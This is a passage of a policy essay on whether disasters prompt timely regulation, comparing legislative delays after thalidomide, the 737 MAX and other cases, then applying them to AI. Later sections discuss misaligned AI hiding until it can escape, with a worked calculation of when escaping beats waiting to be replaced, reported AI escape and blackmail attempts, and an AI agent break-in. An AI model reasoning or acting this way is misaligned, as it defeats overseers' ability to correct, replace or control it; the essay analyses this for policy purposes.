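An informational cascade can mislead people who are all reasoning sensibly. For example, neighbours might decide in turn whether a chemical is dangerous. Each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time, and each hears what the earlier ones concluded. If the first two say it is dangerous, the third should agree even if her own evidence points the other way, because hers is one piece of evidence against two. Everyone after her is in the same position. If the chemical is safe, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two are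 both wrong and everyone else repeats their mistake.

Kuran and Sunstein's examples of costly errors include the scares over Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State, and over Alar, a chemical used on apples. They recommend protecting civil servants from sudden public demands, weighing costs against benefits, and publishing reliable information about risks. But they accept that campaigns built on vivid events often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

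Mass shootings caused about 0.13% of American gun deaths, yet Luca and colleagues estimate that each death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of gun bills as about 125 ordinary gun homicides. Although this response is out of proportion to the harm, they point out that legislators may not be overreacting, because a shocking event can break a deadlock over changes that people have wanted for years.

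Protecting experts from public pressure also has a drawback. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue in *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein, that disputes about risk are partly disputes about values. They want procedures that respect different values and still produce rational rules. Their objection is especially strong for AI, because experts disagree about how large the danger is and cannot settle the question by counting past accidents.

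The reorganisation of American emergency management after September 11, 2001 shows how a crisis law can do harm. Congress moved FEMA, the federal disaster agency, into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks had revealed little wrong with emergency management, and that the new emphasis on terrorism weakened preparation for natural disasters. Hurricane Katrina exposed this weakness in 2005. Birkland adds that FEMA was already in decline before the attacks and that Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency, so the law is only partly to blame.

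### Whether good rules survive

Law professors have had a similar argument about finance. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the financial crisis. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano traces the high cost of carrying out the Dodd-Frank Act to its political origins. Some critics go further and say laws passed after a crash are always flawed, so legislators should avoid them.

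Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that a crisis may be investors' only chance to get a law passed. Suppose a rule would save 10 million investors $20 each and cost five banks $20 million each. The investors would gain $200 million in total and the banks would lose $100 million, so the rule is worth having. But no investor will spend a week lobbying for $20, while every bank will hire lobbyists to save $20 million. A crisis makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organise the investors.

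Coffee therefore worries less about bad drafting than about what happens after the alarm fades. The industry regains its influence, officials carry out the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and legislators eventually cut the law back. He calls this rise and fall of regulation the "Regulatory Sine Curve". By early 2012, less than two years after the Dodd-Frank Act passed, the government had considerably relaxed its rules on executive pay. Coffee accepts that crisis laws often contain mistakes, but thinks the industry usually gets those removed quickly.

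Romano and Coffee could both be right, since a law can be badly written and then badly enforced. Hail and colleagues found that corporate scandals tend to become more common after new regulations, with a significant effect in 15 of the 26 countries they studied. The rules may have been weak, or companies may have moved their misconduct elsewhere. Clearer rules may also have made misconduct easier to recognise, so the finding does not settle the argument.

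Coffee's cycle fits some older disasters better than others. The first Trump administration loosened the drilling rules that followed Deepwater Horizon, and nuclear plant owners left some improvements required after Three Mile Island unfinished for years. But the 1962 drug law has survived decades of criticism.

One reason may be whether the industry benefits from a weak regulator. It does when officials have to find violations, because companies can carry on as before. But when a product needs approval before sale, a slow regulator keeps it off the market. Drug companies therefore had reason to want the FDA to have enough staff, and they could not sell new drugs by waiting for public interest to fade. An AI law that let companies release models until an official found a danger would be more exposed to Coffee's cycle than one that required approval first, although a later Congress could weaken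 either.

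## How long binding rules take

Premise 5 of the countercase requires that a rule take effect before irreversible harm occurs. Governments have restricted a dangerous product within a day or two of a disaster, but some have taken years to pass a law about it. Some of this variation is real, and some comes from measuring different things.

### Four clocks

People who call a response fast or slow may be timing any of four things, each starting with the disaster:

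- The order clock runs until officials first use an existing power to ground, suspend or shut something down.
- The statute clock runs until a new law passes.
- The rule clock runs until an agency issues the detailed requirements that companies must follow.
- The full-effect clock runs until every company has to comply.

The four can differ by years after a single event. After the second 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day. Congress took almost 22 months to pass a law on certifying aircraft. In April 2024, five years after the crash, the FAA issued a rule under that law on how manufacturers manage safety, and gave them until 2027 to comply fully. The same crash can therefore be cited as evidence that governments act quickly or slowly, depending on which date is used.

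### When thalidomide's clock should start

The starting date matters just as much. President Kennedy signed the drug amendments on 10 October 1962, but the count could reasonably start from at least three different dates.

The earliest starting date is 15 November 1961, when the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the manufacturer that he suspected thalidomide of causing birth defects, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The law took 329 days from then, 317 days (10.4 months) from 27 November, when the company withdrew the drug in West Germany, and 87 days (2.9 months) from 15 July 1962, when the *Washington Post* published its article about Frances Kelsey.

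The 87 days measure how quickly Congress acted once the public was alarmed. That is the right figure for testing whether publicity moves legislators, but it leaves out the eight months between the German withdrawal and the article. Thousands of Americans were still taking the drug during those months, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* In *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, Hamburg, a later head of the FDA, calls the law a response to the birth of thousands of malformed children "in Europe and elsewhere". By that description, the count would start with events in Europe.

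The new requirements for clinical trials took effect some months after the signing, on 7 February 1963, 207 days after the article. In 1984 the FDA was still finishing its review of whether older drugs worked. The American response to thalidomide took three months if measured to the signing, but more than twenty years if it includes that review.

For AI, the earlier starting dates are probably more useful, because a dangerous model can do harm from the day it exists, whether or not the press has covered it.

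### The delays compared

The table below gives the statute clock for the main cases and four others, which add some breadth:

- The *Titanic* sank in April 1912. That summer, Congress required radio stations and their operators to hold federal licences and to give priority to distress signals.
- In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. The European Economic Community later adopted a directive on major industrial accidents.
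- In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Congress then passed a "right-to-know" law, which makes American companies disclose the hazardous chemicals they hold and release.
- In 2017 a fire spread through combustible cladding on Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. Parliament eventually created a new regulator for tall residential buildings.

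Each duration runs from the date of the disaster or, if the harm emerged gradually, from the date it became known. For unfinished cases, the duration runs to 1 December 2026.

| Disaster | Clock starts | Statute | Months | A later or separate step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* | 15 April 1912 | 13 August 1912 | 3.9 | Act in force, December 1912 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | 14 October 1937 | 25 June 1938 | 8.3 | Most provisions in force, June 1939 |
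| Grand Canyon collision | 30 June 1956 | 23 August 1958 | 25.8 | New agency at work, December 1958 |
| Thalidomide, US | 15 July 1962 | 10 October 1962 | 2.9 | Trial rules in force, February 1963 |
| Thalidomide, Britain | 27 November 1961 | 25 October 1968 | 82.9 | Licensing began, 1971 |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | 27 November 1961 | 24 August 1976 | 176.9 | Act in force, 1978 |
| Seveso | 10 July 1976 | 24 June 1982 | 71.5 | Deadline for national laws, January 1984 |
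| Three Mile Island | 28 March 1979 | No major safety statute | 572+ | Emergency-planning rule, August 1980 |
| Bhopal, US law | 3 December 1984 | 17 October 1986 | 22.4 | First reports on releases due, July 1988 |
| Exxon Valdez | 24 March 1989 | 18 August 1990 | 16.8 | Single-hull tankers gone, 2015 |
| TWA Flight 800 | 17 July 1996 | None on fuel tanks | 364+ | FAA rule, July 2008 |
| Colgan Air crash | 12 February 2009 | 1 August 2010 | 17.6 | 1,500-hour rule in force, August 2013 |
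| Deepwater Horizon | 20 April 2010 | None on drilling safety | 199+ | Well-control rule, April 2016 |
| Fukushima, Germany | 11 March 2011 | 31 July 2011 | 4.7 | Last reactors closed, April 2023 |
| Grenfell Tower | 14 June 2017 | 28 April 2022 | 58.4 | Stricter building approvals, October 2023 |
| 737 MAX (first crash) | 29 October 2018 | 27 December 2020 | 26.0 | Safety-management rule, April 2024 |
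| East Palestine | 3 February 2023 | None on rail safety | 45+ | Two-person crew rule, April 2024 |
| Chatbot suicides, California | 22 October 2024 | 13 October 2025 | 11.7 | Annual reports due from July 2027 |
| Grok images, EU | About 1 January 2026 | 8 July 2026 | About 6 | Ban in force, December 2026 |
| AI agent break-in | 21 July 2026 | None | 4+ | None |

The table omits treaties, such as those adopted after Chernobyl, because they bind governments rather than companies. It includes the Seveso directive, which also bound governments, because the directive required them to pass laws for companies. The table also omits the Cruise crash, because California responded mainly by suspending a permit.

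The median time for the 15 finished cases is 17.6 months. This understates how long lawmaking takes because it leaves out the disasters after which legislators have taken longest. Four of the five unfinished cases have already lasted at least 45 months, so they will fall in the slower half whenever they end, and including them raises the median to 25.8 months. The fifth, the break-in, is too recent to place in either half.

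Three Mile Island and TWA Flight 800 may not belong in the calculation, since regulators could write the necessary rules without a new statute. Without those two, the median is 22.4 months, the time Congress took after Bhopal. Starting the 737 MAX clock at the second crash and keeping all four unfinished cases also gives 22.4 months. So about 22 months is a reasonable round figure for these disasters.

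The table's median delay is not an estimate for disasters in general, because famous cases are a biased sample. If fewer than half of all serious disasters ever lead to a statute, there is no finite median delay for disasters in general. The table also counts thalidomide three times, once for each country, but comparing those delays is useful because all three countries were responding to the same news.

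### Where the time goes

Legislators do not always wait for investigations to finish. The public inquiry into the Grenfell fire published its final report in September 2024, more than two years after the Building Safety Act became law. An independent review had recommended a new system of regulation in May 2018, and turning its recommendations into law took almost four more years.

Drafting and negotiation account for much of the delay after Seveso. The European Commission proposed its directive in 1979, three years after the accident. All the national governments then had to agree on it, which took another three years. The fastest laws in the table mostly avoided this stage because a proposal already existed. When the *Titanic* sank, for example, Congress was already considering radio licensing.

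A second disaster can speed up regulation. In August 1985 a chemical leak at a plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. The plant belonged to Union Carbide, the parent company of the Indian firm responsible for Bhopal. The right-to-know law came about 14 months after this leak and 22 months after Bhopal.

A statute often leaves the details to an agency, which can take longer than the legislature did. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that 16 federal rules took an average of about four years from start to final version, with one FDA rule taking 13, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that a study by the campaign group Public Citizen found an average of about 2.5 years for rules with large economic effects. The two studies covered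 different rules, and Public Citizen counted only the time after a rule first appeared in the government's published agenda, which leaves out any earlier work.

Agencies sometimes ask for public comments before writing a proposal. Public Citizen found that rules with this extra step took over four years. Legal Planet warns that the step may not cause the delay, because agencies may use it mainly for complicated or contentious rules.

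People often blame White House review for slow rules. Most agencies must send their major rules, with estimates of costs and benefits, to a White House office before issuing them. Towns (2009), a congressman urging the White House to avoid undue delay, pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency took an average of five and a half years per rule in GAO's study. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which was exempt from this review, took about one year.

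That comparison exaggerates how much time the review adds. The review took 50 days on average from 1994 to 2011, according to EDF's *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting* (2013), and even the 140-day average of early 2013 would explain only a small part of a gap of four and a half years. Some officials told GAO that agencies also do more checking beforehand because they expect the review, and the 50 days do not include that time. But pollution rules may also be harder to write than financial disclosure rules.

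Lawsuits can delay a rule further. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency set limits on fine particles in the air. The courts did not settle all the challenges until 2002, and the agency then took several more years to issue the rule that put the limits into practice.

Phase-in periods differ from the other delays because legislators choose them. The long phase-in for double hulls probably made the 1990 oil-spill law easier to pass. A long phase-in is tolerable if the danger stays about the same from year to year.

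Congress can shorten the process by settling more of the details itself. It wrote the date of the 1,500-hour requirement into the law that followed the Colgan crash, so the requirement did not depend on when the FAA finished a rule. Congress can also let an agency skip the usual published proposal. GAO studied 123 major rules that agencies had issued without one. For 84 of them, the agencies cited a statute that authorised or required skipping the proposal, dictated the rule's content, or set a deadline too short for a proposal.

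### What emergency powers avoid

Emergency orders avoid most of these delays. Officials can act on suspicion under an existing legal power, as they did with the 737 MAX. They usually do not have to publish a proposal or wait for a cost-benefit review, and there is no phase-in. Germany announced its nuclear moratorium after three days, and California suspended Cruise's permits after 22.

Courts can still intervene, and orders tend to be temporary, as the 2010 suspension of deepwater drilling showed. An order can give regulators time to write a permanent rule, but it does not replace one.

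The speed of an emergency order is also slightly misleading, because a legislature first had to create the power to issue it. The FAA's power to ground the 737 MAX goes back to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, so Congress had done part of the work sixty years earlier. An agency without such a power has to wait for a statute.

### How far AI could advance in the meantime

Time horizons offer one way to compare these delays with the pace of AI. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need rather than how long the model takes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates, which mostly concern software tasks.

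In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated from METR's data that the horizon at 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with one newer model included. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also gives a doubling time of roughly four months, down from an earlier seven.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. Suppose the model that causes a disaster can complete tasks that take a person one hour:

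- After three months, about what Congress needed once the thalidomide story broke, the factor is 2^0.75, or about 1.7. New models can complete tasks of 1.7 hours.
- After 22 months, the horizon has doubled 5.5 times and the factor is about 45. New models can complete tasks of 45 hours, which is more than a working week.

Legislators who spent 22 months on a bill would therefore be regulating much more capable systems than the one that alarmed them. If an agency then took another 30 months to finish its rules, which is Public Citizen's average, the total would be 52 months, or 13 doublings. The one-hour task would grow to 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A figure that large is more a reason not to extend the trend so far than evidence that such models will exist.

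Even the 22-month figure is uncertain, because the tests are close to their limits. METR's older tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The longest task in AISI's cybersecurity tests was 12 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

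The trend may also fail to hold. AISI calls its fitted curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Anthropic accepts that growth could flatten for lack of computing power, electricity or new ideas, but considers this unlikely. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the increase over 22 months would be about 9-fold instead of 45-fold.

Growth could also be faster. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that METR's new doubling time is about 3.6 months, which would mean a 69-fold increase over 22 months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in a separate review that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found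 most useful. METR's access also depends on what the companies allow (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

A different objection is that time horizons exaggerate what AI can do at work. The tests favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that real work is much messier than the test tasks. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

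OpenAI's figures are mixed, however. In March 2026 its agents succeeded at an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. At a 23% success rate, then, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. Naam is probably right that agents are still far from reliable on long tasks, but they are improving quickly compared with the pace at which legislatures act.

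A 45-fold increase in task length does not mean a 45-fold increase in danger, because some harms need only a short task and a more capable model may also have better safeguards. But a law written around particular models or abilities could be out of date by the time it passes. The 1962 drug amendments avoided this problem by requiring approval for any new drug, including those not yet invented. A similar requirement for AI would cover future models, though the regulator would need tests that kept up with them. METR says measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. A regulator that already had the power to hold back releases could run such a test before each one, whereas a legislature that started after a disaster would still be holding hearings. But a time horizon measures only what a model can do, and the regulator would also need to know whether the model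 is misaligned.

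## Would an AI disaster come early and visibly enough?

Even a fast legislature can't respond if the first serious AI disaster leaves nobody able to pass a law. Premise 3 of the countercase is that AI will cause a salient disaster before it causes an irreversible one. Many people in the AI industry expect a survivable disaster soon. Whether it would lead governments to control the risk of an irreversible one depends on what kind of system causes it and whether anyone can identify the cause.

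### Forecasts of an AI "Chernobyl"

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the Guardian that an AI "Chernobyl" could come that year or the next, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). He was thinking of an AI attack that cuts off electricity around the world or stops the global payment system for a week. He expected humanity to recover and world leaders, except President Trump, to come to their senses. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reported that he considers such a catastrophe only a matter of time.

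Hinton also compared the summer's AI agent incidents to Three Mile Island. The history of nuclear power is less encouraging than he suggests, because the treaties adopted within five months of Chernobyl put no limits on reactors. His exception for Trump matters a great deal, since Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for the public and political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months (between April and October 2027). OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

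These forecasts deserve some weight because insiders know about unreleased models and unpublished near misses. But Curi's insiders are anonymous, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues disagree.

The companies are preparing mainly by educating members of Congress. According to Curi, executives believe regulation can't pass now but want to influence the laws politicians turn to after a catastrophe. Kingdon would call these executives policy entrepreneurs. After an AI disaster, Congress would therefore have proposals from the industry as well as from its critics to choose from.

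### Why weaker systems may fail first

Cutting off a city's electricity is much easier than permanently disabling every government, so AI systems should become capable of causing a blackout first. Weaker systems are also more likely to be clumsy. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left enough traces for the company to detect and stop them.

The chance of an early warning depends on how long the gap is between the first AI systems that can do serious harm and the first that can do irreversible harm. Suppose each year of that gap brings a 20% chance of a disaster that everyone notices. The chance of at least one is 36% over two years, 67% over five and 89% over ten. The 20% is invented, but the comparison shows why people who expect rapid AI progress have less faith in early warnings.

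Criminals and careless users will also cause harm, which makes an early disaster more likely. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial companies in which one hacker allegedly used AI to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. Such crimes can make a government take AI more seriously, but they are evidence of what people do with AI and provide little evidence of whether a model would pursue its own aims.

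### Whether slow adoption leaves time to respond

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, which is a reason to expect a long interval. Narayanan distinguishes AI methods, applications and adoption, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Harvard's announcement of a talk he gave. Researchers may invent a better way to train models, but companies still have to turn it into products, and hospitals or power companies then have to change how they work to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects over decades and think existing institutions can keep humans in control, according to a summary by Aalborg University, which assigns their essay to students.

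If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the first accidents will happen while few organisations depend on AI, and regulators will be able to correct problems one industry at a time. The fast progress of AI models in 2026 does not by itself refute their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warned that people who moved towards the view because one model, GPT-5, disappointed them might have misunderstood the view.

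*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first. It argues that this doesn't make AI similar to earlier technologies, because a slow transformation can still be of an entirely new kind.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against a model that does harm before anyone has adopted it. One of the models in the July break-in was a prototype with no customers. And Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to become an autonomous superintelligence, so in their view an early disaster may not be followed by an irreversible one. Their argument is a better reason to worry less about AI than to rely on a disaster to bring regulation.

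### Acting from fear before anyone dies

Governments might act without a disaster, because an AI catastrophe would threaten politicians' own lives. If leaders are passive only because they have not understood this, a convincing explanation could have the same effect as a disaster.

Supporters of this view can try to make the danger vivid before anyone is harmed, as the film *The China Syndrome* did for nuclear power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether researchers could set up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warning shots.

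Laboratory demonstrations have had limited success so far. Yudkowsky and Soares note in their If Anyone Builds It supplement that AI models have already tried to escape from their servers and to blackmail people who planned to modify them. Sceptics could dismiss these results because the tests were contrived, the behaviour was rare and the models might have been playing a role.

Leaders also won't act out of fear unless they believe the warning. Trump had heard it by September 2026 and called the issue a hoax. A leader who believes it may fear a rival country's AI even more and respond by speeding up their own country's work.

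### Why a dangerous system might stay hidden

A misaligned system has a reason to behave well while humans can still stop it, because its developer will retrain it or shut it down if it pursues its own aims too early. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would give no warning shots, so any disaster that humanity survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI.

This argument assumes that waiting improves the system's chances. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of escaping human control if it tries now and a 60% chance if it waits two years, but its developer may replace it before then:

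- If the chance of replacement is 50%, waiting gives it a 30% chance of success (0.5 × 0.6), so it should wait.
- If the chance of replacement is 95%, waiting gives it only a 3% chance (0.05 × 0.6), so it should try now, even though it will probably fail.

AI companies replace their models often, and a model's successor might not share its aims. Some misaligned systems might therefore act early, despite the risk of failure, and get caught. Others might overestimate their chances of success. Several companies run many systems, and one public failure among them would be enough to give a warning.

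But catching the clumsy systems may not help for long. Retraining a model that misbehaves may make it behave better or make it better at hiding its misbehaviour, and tests that look only at behaviour may not show which has happened.

Developers can also keep worrying results to themselves. Outsiders learned whose models had attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI told them.

### When everyone can see the smoke

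*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses a 1968 psychology experiment to explain why people may ignore a visible danger. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

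Yudkowsky thinks people don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. A fire alarm solves this because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects no equivalent for AI, because people will always be able to argue about what a sign of danger means.

His essay is about signs that human-level AI is near. A disaster would differ from those signs because the public and officials learn of a focusing event at about the same time, so everyone knows that everyone else has heard about the harm. But they may still disagree about what it means. After a blackout, nobody would doubt that the power had failed, but people could blame an AI developer, a foreign government or the electricity company.

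Governments could get a clearer warning of an AI disaster by deciding in advance which events count as warning signs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring AI providers to report any event that weakens a claim in a system's "national security case", the argument that the system does not threaten national security. For example, if a provider had claimed that a model could not leave its test environment, it would have to report an escape even if the model did no damage.

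The proposal borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological agents. A report to an agency might not alarm the public, but officials would not have to argue about whether the event was serious enough to count.

### Blaming the wrong thing

Suppose Hinton's blackout happens. One electricity company blames a faulty software update, another finds that someone stole a password, and the government suspects a foreign state. Each could be partly right even if a single AI agent had planned the attack. By the time investigators traced it to the agent, much of the public might have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

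The South Korean campaign shows that people can blame many different parties for even an ordinary crime. Curi reports that the hacker, from China, allegedly stole the data with tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. People could blame the hacker, the banks' security, the Chinese developers or Anthropic.

A late explanation of a disaster can still lead to regulation. The FBI spent more than a year looking for evidence of a crime behind the explosion of TWA Flight 800, but the crash eventually led to a rule on fuel tanks. A similar delay would be much more dangerous with AI if the next accident could be far worse than the last.

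Even if everyone agrees on what caused a disaster, they may draw the wrong lesson from it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI model into helping to make a bioweapon. AI companies might then say that the trick worked because the model was not intelligent enough, and that the solution is to build a more intelligent one.

After a cyberattack, governments would have a partly sound reason to speed up AI development. Hugging Face needed a capable AI model to analyse the attack on its systems, and Curi reports that most cybersecurity professionals see AI as the only answer to harmful uses of models that anyone can download. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reaches a similar conclusion that does not depend on a disaster, arguing that AI is so unusual that the United States and the West must keep control of its direction.

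The wrong lesson from a disaster could sometimes favour stricter rules. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians might likewise use a small disaster caused by a weak AI to ban superintelligence. But this could happen only if people in government already wanted the ban, which is another reason to prepare before a disaster.

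People may also become used to AI incidents. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the reaction to earlier warning signs as a collective shrug and predicted that slightly more determined escape attempts would not be news. The July 2026 break-in was a much larger step, and it received international coverage and led to several bills. Their prediction may still hold for smaller, later incidents. A second serious break-in might cause more alarm than the first, because people would see a trend, but a tenth might cause hardly any.

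### What the response to COVID-19 predicts

Nate Soares was already sceptical in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), three years before the book. In their supplement, he and Yudkowsky argue from the response to COVID-19. Few scientists work on making viruses more dangerous, and they think the work has had negligible benefits, so a ban would have done little harm. If governments would not ban it after a pandemic that might have started in a laboratory, they seem even less likely to halt a technology worth trillions of dollars.

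The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Soares that COVID-19 is only one example, and that governments can be good at a hard task while failing at an easier one. He put the chance that governments would behave sensibly on AI at perhaps 10%. Other commenters mentioned the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the destruction of most chemical weapons. Another, Kaj Sotala, recalled research suggesting that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war, and companies could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

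Many people want frontier AI, so nuclear weapons are the better comparison. Even with nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly agreed on keeping them from other countries, and both kept their own. A similar agreement on AI might restrict smaller countries while the leading developers continued building it.

The COVID-19 argument has also weakened since Yudkowsky and Soares made it, because in July 2026 the US government banned federal funding of the most dangerous pathogen research. But the policy came more than six years after the pandemic began and did not ban privately funded work.

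Yudkowsky makes a more general claim in his fire alarm essay, which he calls the "law of continued failure". He argues that a country incompetent enough to protect everyone's bank account with a nine-digit number will not fix the system after the next big theft of passwords, because a competent country would not have made the mistake to begin with.

Past disasters give this claim mixed support. The FAA forecast more 737 MAX crashes and still let the aircraft fly, which fits the claim well. But American nuclear regulators and companies ignored the stuck valve in Ohio in 1977 and then, after 1979, greatly improved how they shared lessons from such incidents. Organisations that fail badly can learn, at least when investigators can show them exactly what went wrong.

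Some researchers hope that a warning shot would influence AI companies more than governments. In reply to Soares, Evan Hubinger said he mainly hoped for changes at companies already sensitive to the risks. Rohin Shah expected a warning shot to bring more alignment research and make companies more willing to use the results. OpenAI's decision to restrict its research after the July break-in is some evidence for this view, though a company can reverse such a decision at any time.

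### Obstacles on the day after

Even if a disaster came early and everyone agreed that AI caused it, governments would have trouble stopping dangerous systems. The planners Curi describes expected Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly after winning the midterm elections, and to run into several obstacles.

One obstacle is economic dependence. Slowing the construction of AI infrastructure could badly hurt a fragile economy. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure and that many new investors had just bought its shares. A Democratic aide told Curi that Congress had cooperated in earlier emergencies, during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. It did, but mostly by spending money, and in 2008 it rescued the banks because the economy depended on them. It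 might rescue AI companies for the same reason.

Governments could reduce the cost by leaving existing AI services running and stopping only the development of more powerful models. Germany did something similar in 2011, when it closed eight nuclear reactors and kept nine running. But AI companies are spending so much because they expect better models, so even this limited halt would probably cause large losses.

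Models that anyone can download are harder to stop, because no order can recall every copy. Curi reports that experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems, although a required kill switch has support from both parties and some of the industry. An order would still work against a model that runs only on its developer's computers, so it would be most useful before the developer, or a thief, released the model to the public.

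Rivalry between states may be the most serious obstacle. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a warning shot alone would not slow a winner-takes-all race. In its model, two rivals each decide when AI is valuable enough to deploy. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, has an 80% chance of going safely, and otherwise does $100 billion of damage to each side:

- A rival afraid of coming second deploys once the prize is worth $12.5 billion (10 ÷ 0.8).
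- A planner who counts the damage to both sides waits until it is worth $62.5 billion, which is (10 + 2 × 0.2 × 100) ÷ 0.8.

Now a warning shot convinces both rivals that a disaster would do $200 billion of damage to each of them. The planner would wait to deploy until the prize was worth $112.5 billion, but the rivals still deploy at $12.5 billion, because each expects to suffer the damage no matter which of them causes it.

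However, a warning shot may also make both rivals less confident that their systems are safe, as well as changing estimates of the damage. If the chance of safe deployment falls from 80% to 40%, they wait until the prize is worth $25 billion. This is some restraint, but far less than the planner's, who would now wait until the prize is worth $625 billion, which is (10 + 2 × 0.6 × 200) ÷ 0.4.

Judging by the model, a warning shot would help if it led governments to change the rewards of the race, for example by sharing the prize. If the loser received 40% of the prize in the original example, both rivals would wait until it was worth $62.5 billion, just as the planner would. Companies or states would have to agree to this before anyone won. Slow adoption could have a similar effect without an agreement, because the loser could still earn something while customers decided what to use. If Narayanan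 and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, the race may be less dangerous than the model implies.

Inspections could help too, though not at every stage. A country that could see its rival was years behind would have less reason to hurry, but if it saw that its rival was about to win, it might rush out an unsafe system.

Hinton told Kennedy that he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument that it should carry on in case China gets there first, and he wants to slow AI development down.

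### An illustrative calculation

Four things have to happen for a disaster to lead to good regulation. The numbers below are invented, and each is the chance that one of these things happens if the earlier ones have.

| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A noticeable disaster comes before an irreversible one | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Governments correctly attribute it to AI | 0.7 | 0.56 |
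| They respond with binding rules | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| The rules are adequate and take effect in time | 0.4 | 0.11 |

Three of the four steps each have at least a 50% chance, but the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance. The next table shows how much the result changes when the probability of one step changes and the others stay the same.

| Step changed | Result if the step is certain | Result if its chance is only 0.1 |
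|---|---|---|
| Early disaster | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Correct attribution | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Binding response | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| Adequate and timely rules | 0.28 | 0.028 |

With these numbers, supporters of the countercase would strengthen it most by showing that the rules would be good enough and fast enough. Drafting good rules in advance would help. Critics would weaken it most by showing that an early disaster is unlikely, for instance because dangerous systems would hide. Yudkowsky and Soares would mostly dispute the last step. They think a survivable disaster is possible but expect people to draw the wrong lesson from it.

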